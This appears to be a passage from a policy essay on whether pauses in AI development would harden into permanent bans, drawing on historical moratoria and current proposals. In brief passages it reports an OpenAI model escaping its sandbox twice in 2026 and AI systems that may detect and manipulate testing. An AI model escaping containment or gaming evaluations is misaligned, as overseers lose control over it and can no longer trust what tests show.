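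4. Governments would therefore extend a temporary pause by default.

He put the chance of a long restriction at 10% to 50%. He defined a long restriction as legal limits that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

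Barnett's range covers outright bans and licensing so strict that it amounts to a ban, as well as pauses that harden, so it differs from the chance that a pause hardens once a government has adopted it. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a temporary pause and a 20% chance of a long restriction, and half of the long restrictions would begin as temporary pauses. The chance that a pause hardens is then 10% out of 40%, or one in four.

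### How the premises fare against the cases

Some of the fourteen halts compared earlier, such as the American offshore drilling ban, lasted for many years and then ended, so the fourteen do not divide neatly into short pauses and indefinite bans.

Some of Barnett's examples are also weaker than they look. He counted the 2014 pause on virus research among those that governments quickly lifted, but a wider restriction followed. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he counted among those that became law, collapsed before the treaty. Germany's three-month reactor moratorium did lead to a ban, but this largely restored an older policy.

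The premise about proof is stronger. New York's health department and Britain's Conservatives both asked for more certainty about fracking than anyone provided. Trials can seldom rule out a rare disaster, even for a machine that always behaves the same way, and an AI system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. The AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

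But regulators do not have to demand strict proof. The NRC licenses reactors on "reasonable assurance" of safety, and biologists resumed recombinant DNA experiments under containment rules before they knew how dangerous the work was. Barnett's second premise makes a long pause likely only if lawmakers write a strict standard of proof into the pause or officials later adopt one.

None of the fourteen halts offers a good parallel for the sudden jump in Barnett's third premise. He noted that the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, companies could buy about 15% more computing power for the same money after a six-month pause, and 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. American reactor builders instead lost skilled workers and suppliers during decades without construction. AI companies would also lose people in a long pause,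 but chips would keep improving as long as customers wanted them for other purposes.

A large jump is a good reason to restart in steps. It is weaker evidence that officials would refuse to restart at all, because foreign competitors with the same chips would put pressure on them to hurry.

Whether a pause is extended by default depends on its wording. A pause with an end date lapses unless somebody acts, although Swiss legislators readily extended theirs five times. Among the fourteen halts, the best predictor of whether a halt ended was whether organized users wanted the activity back, and AI companies are organized. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that lobbies against audits would presumably lobby against a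 second year of a pause. An AI pause therefore looks more like the halts that ended, though German utilities were also organized and still had to close their reactors.

### Whether people could live with a long halt

Barnett thought that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades might take a global police state. If a ban on advanced chips made computing ten times as expensive, and prices then halved every two and a half years, computing would return to its old price in a little over eight years. He also cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. If AI in general improved that fast, the two trends together would cancel the ban's effect in about two years, and governments would have to control ever smaller computers to maintain the pause.

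Jeffrey Heninger, who had studied cases of technological restraint for AI Impacts, replied that long halts in one industry are common and bearable. Other industries kept growing while the United States built almost no new reactors between 1978 and 2023, although someone who knew in 1978 that this would happen might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also expected a long ban to slow AI research sharply as money and talent moved elsewhere, which would undermine the two-year figure. He argued that innovation depends on a few cities and rarely moves abroad when regulation stifles it. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

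Like the AI Impacts list, his examples cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Reactors also had substitutes. Utilities burned coal and gas instead, which did some harm to people's lungs and the climate. Japan as a whole could bear the HPV vaccine suspension, but some women will die of cervical cancer because of it.

Alexander agreed with Heninger that a police state was unlikely, for a different reason. He expected voters to drop a ban as soon as it threatened their laptops and gaming computers. But he also pointed out that California has nearly stopped building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a very competent police state.

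They disagreed more about what a world without AI would be like. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without it ends in catastrophe or severe decline within a century at more than 50%. Heninger thought the second figure was far too high. This disagreement matters for the option-value example, which gave a permanent ban a value of zero. If Alexander is right, the value is negative, and even a modest chance that a pause becomes permanent is a strong argument against it.

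Some supporters of a pause do not see a lasting restriction as a failure. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, wanted a moratorium to lead to permanent oversight by an agency like the FDA, which would quickly clear small or routine systems and hold back powerful new ones until their makers had shown them to be safe. Barnett objected to a halt on building any advanced AI but not to rules that reliably stop dangerous systems, so part of the dispute was about what "pause" meant.

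Manheim also doubted that a restriction would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it no longer mattered. The supersonic rule gives some cause for worry, because it has continued to apply to slower supersonic flights after its stated reason stopped applying to them.

### Rivalry and the opposite danger

A pause may also be too fragile to become permanent. A statute stays in force unless everyone at a veto point agrees to end it, but a voluntary pause needs every participant to keep agreeing. Suppose five companies agree to pause, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The full agreement has a 59% chance of lasting one year and a 7% chance of lasting five.

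Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a promise. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

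A July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

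Anthropic's February change is good evidence that companies expect rivalry to break unilateral pauses, but weaker evidence that rivalry does break them. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before any rival forced it to.

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had stopped its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. By late September the company had resumed, suffered another escape and stopped again, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". These pauses suggest that a company can stop for a while on its own after an embarrassing accident, but they don't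 show that it would stop for years because of an accident that has not happened.

Military rivalry would add to the pressure to end a pause. It helped end the nuclear test moratorium in less than three years, and a government that expects AI to decide wars has at least as strong a reason to leave a pause. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for lifting it, and that rushing to meet that deadline would make a gradual restart difficult.

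Some participants proposed a "surgical" pause to deal with this. The leading company or country would stop just before AI became dangerous and resume just before its rivals caught up. With a two-year lead, it could pause for slightly less than two years. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead is similar. But nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

A national pause could also become permanent at home while AI development moved abroad, much as developers of GM crops moved their research out of the EU. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), expects this if the United States pauses without an international treaty, because computing power, money and talent would regroup in other countries, some of them not democracies. Politicians who had won a domestic moratorium just before an election would have little reason to wait for the treaty. Leicht opposes a pause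 in any case, but his argument should worry supporters of a pause most, because the restriction would not bring the safety they want.

### How current proposals would end

| Proposal | What would lift or loosen the restriction | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not specified | It continues |
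| Federal data center bill, 2026 | Laws on AI safety, workers and data centers, plus a clause ending the moratorium | Congress and the president | It continues |
| Local data center moratoria | Often a date or new zoning rules | Local boards | Many lapse |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Not specified | The current limit stays |

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* has the full wording. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right, had signed the statement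 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

One signer of the Statement on Superintelligence, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, not a temporary pause. It can still be lifted if there is scientific consensus and public support, so it barely fits the definition of a moratorium used here. Those conditions are sensible goals but poor tests for when to lift a ban, because a determined minority of scientists could deny that a consensus existed, and the public could refuse its support for reasons unrelated to safety. The International Whaling Commission had a similar problem because its members disagreed about ethics as well as the number of whales. In a poll quoted in a comment on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the current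 fast, unregulated development.

The terms for ending the moratorium in Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* are stricter than its description as a temporary measure suggests. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passed laws ensuring three things. First, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Second, workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. Third, new data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and would need the consent of nearby communities.

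Even then the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it. This clause avoids a lawsuit over whether the conditions had been met, but it also gives them little legal effect, because a later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of them. Ending it would require the House, the Senate and the president to agree, the same requirement that makes other statutes hard to repeal.

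The bill does require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. These reports would help Congress write rules for data centers but not assess whether AI models are safe. Existing centers could also keep training models.

But the bill would bar exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws, which partly answers Leicht's objection. He replies that supply chains would move over time and that other countries already have a lot of computing power.

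Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill had little chance of advancing in either chamber, according to PBS (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). If it passed, its supporters would include people worried about jobs, electricity prices and the power of technology companies. Many of them would still want the moratorium after researchers had solved the safety problem, and Leicht points out that these concerns have larger constituencies than the fear of a catastrophe does.

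Local moratoria on data centers have much better terms for ending, since many expire on a set date and a county can usually write the zoning rules it is waiting for. But they deal with noise, water and electricity, and a developer refused in one county can build in the next. They would slow AI only if they spread widely enough to make sites scarce.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes adjustable limits instead of a halt. These would cap how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

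One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*th word of a text of *N* words the probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would score 4, and a perfect model would score 1. An agreed number is easier to check than a "broad consensus", but a low score does not show whether people can control the model.

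The approach resembles the containment levels that let recombinant DNA research resume, and it avoids restarting everything at once. It is also the least finished of the four. Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have separately called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If governments created such a body, it could fill those gaps.

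### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a far longer postponement, called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction, then put off irreversible choices until it had worked out what it should aim for. MacAskill has suggested that the reflection might last a million years. Earlier societies confidently accepted slavery and other practices that their descendants condemned. Ours probably makes mistakes too, and an irreversible choice could make them permanent.

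Nick Bostrom had earlier explained why a utilitarian might accept even a huge delay. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1% of its value, so reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would justify it. Barnett objected that this argument treats people alive today as replaceable, gives distant benefits full weight and assumes that the civilization at the end of the delay will be just as good. Discounting distant benefits by only 0.1% a year would cut the delay justified by the same reduction in risk from 10 million years to about ten.

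The long reflection would end only when a condition was met that no person or institution could easily certify. People may never agree on what to aim for, and those who grow up during the delay may come to see it as natural. Yet the restraint seems much more likely to collapse than to become permanent. If each generation has a 95% chance of keeping it, it has about a 13% chance of surviving 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, each generation's chance of abandoning it could be no more than about 1 in 58,000. Most of Heninger's historical evidence concerns halts of about 50 years.

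Smaller postponements are more realistic, and different mechanisms would affect each. Space settlement resembles Antarctic mining in the 1980s, since almost nobody would lose an existing business. Governments could therefore adopt a restraint fairly easily, and it might last because few organized users would press to end it. If changing the rule required unanimity, any one country could keep it in place. Evidence starvation would be a smaller problem, because outposts that depended on supplies from Earth could teach people about living in space and would be easy to close. The main weakness is defection, since one country that founded a self-sufficient settlement could make the choice for everybody.

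Postponing legal rights for AI systems, such as a right to own property, would probably be easier to keep up and harder to end. Companies and their customers benefit from AI systems that have no claims of their own, so the policy would have supporters from the start. The systems could not vote or sue. If they could suffer, people might not notice, and officials would get little blame for waiting. Anyone who thought the systems had interests would presumably have to prove it, and there is no accepted test.

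Granting rights too early could be just as hard to reverse. If a company could make a million copies of a system that owned property or voted, the copies would be a powerful group with a reason to defend those rights. Legislatures could start with limited protections they could withdraw, such as rules against causing apparent distress for no purpose, and leave property and voting rights until later.

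### Choices for anyone drafting a pause

An end date makes supporters of a pause defend it again, though the Swiss extensions show that this achieves little when a comfortable majority likes the restriction. A pause on AI could also expire before anyone knew whether the systems were safe. If a legislature deadlocks, people who think the danger is catastrophic will want the pause to continue, while people who think it is small will want it to lapse. A compulsory vote every two years, based on a published review of the evidence, would suit both groups better than no required vote, but they would still have to agree on what happens if the vote fails.

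Someone bound by a pause should be able to meet the condition for lifting it, as the biologists could in 1974. California's reactor ban set a condition that nobody bound by it could meet. Even when a condition is achievable, people may be tempted to meet it only on paper, as the NRC arguably did when it resumed licensing without a waste repository. For AI, outside evaluators could set the tests and keep some secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

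Research funding helps only if the results can change the decision. The Swiss parliament and the whaling commission both had new research and kept their moratoria anyway. Drafters could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which findings would lead them to loosen the pause.

They would also have to decide what research to allow. Belrose argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theories developed before such models existed had misled the field. Stopping all work on powerful models could therefore prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end a pause. Letting researchers study these models in secure facilities would follow the recombinant DNA precedent, but a model can escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did, and can copy itself more easily than a weakened strain of *E. coli* can.

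Somebody must have the power to lift a pause. One body that can act alone may end a pause sooner, but it can also abandon one easily, as British ministers briefly did with their fracking moratorium. A company can drop its own promise just as quickly. A treaty that required unanimity would make a pause hard to lift, because any member could block the decision. A reasonable compromise would be an international agency that could loosen limits in steps by a large majority and tighten them quickly after an accident. However, governments that want an advantage over one another would first have to agree to create the agency.
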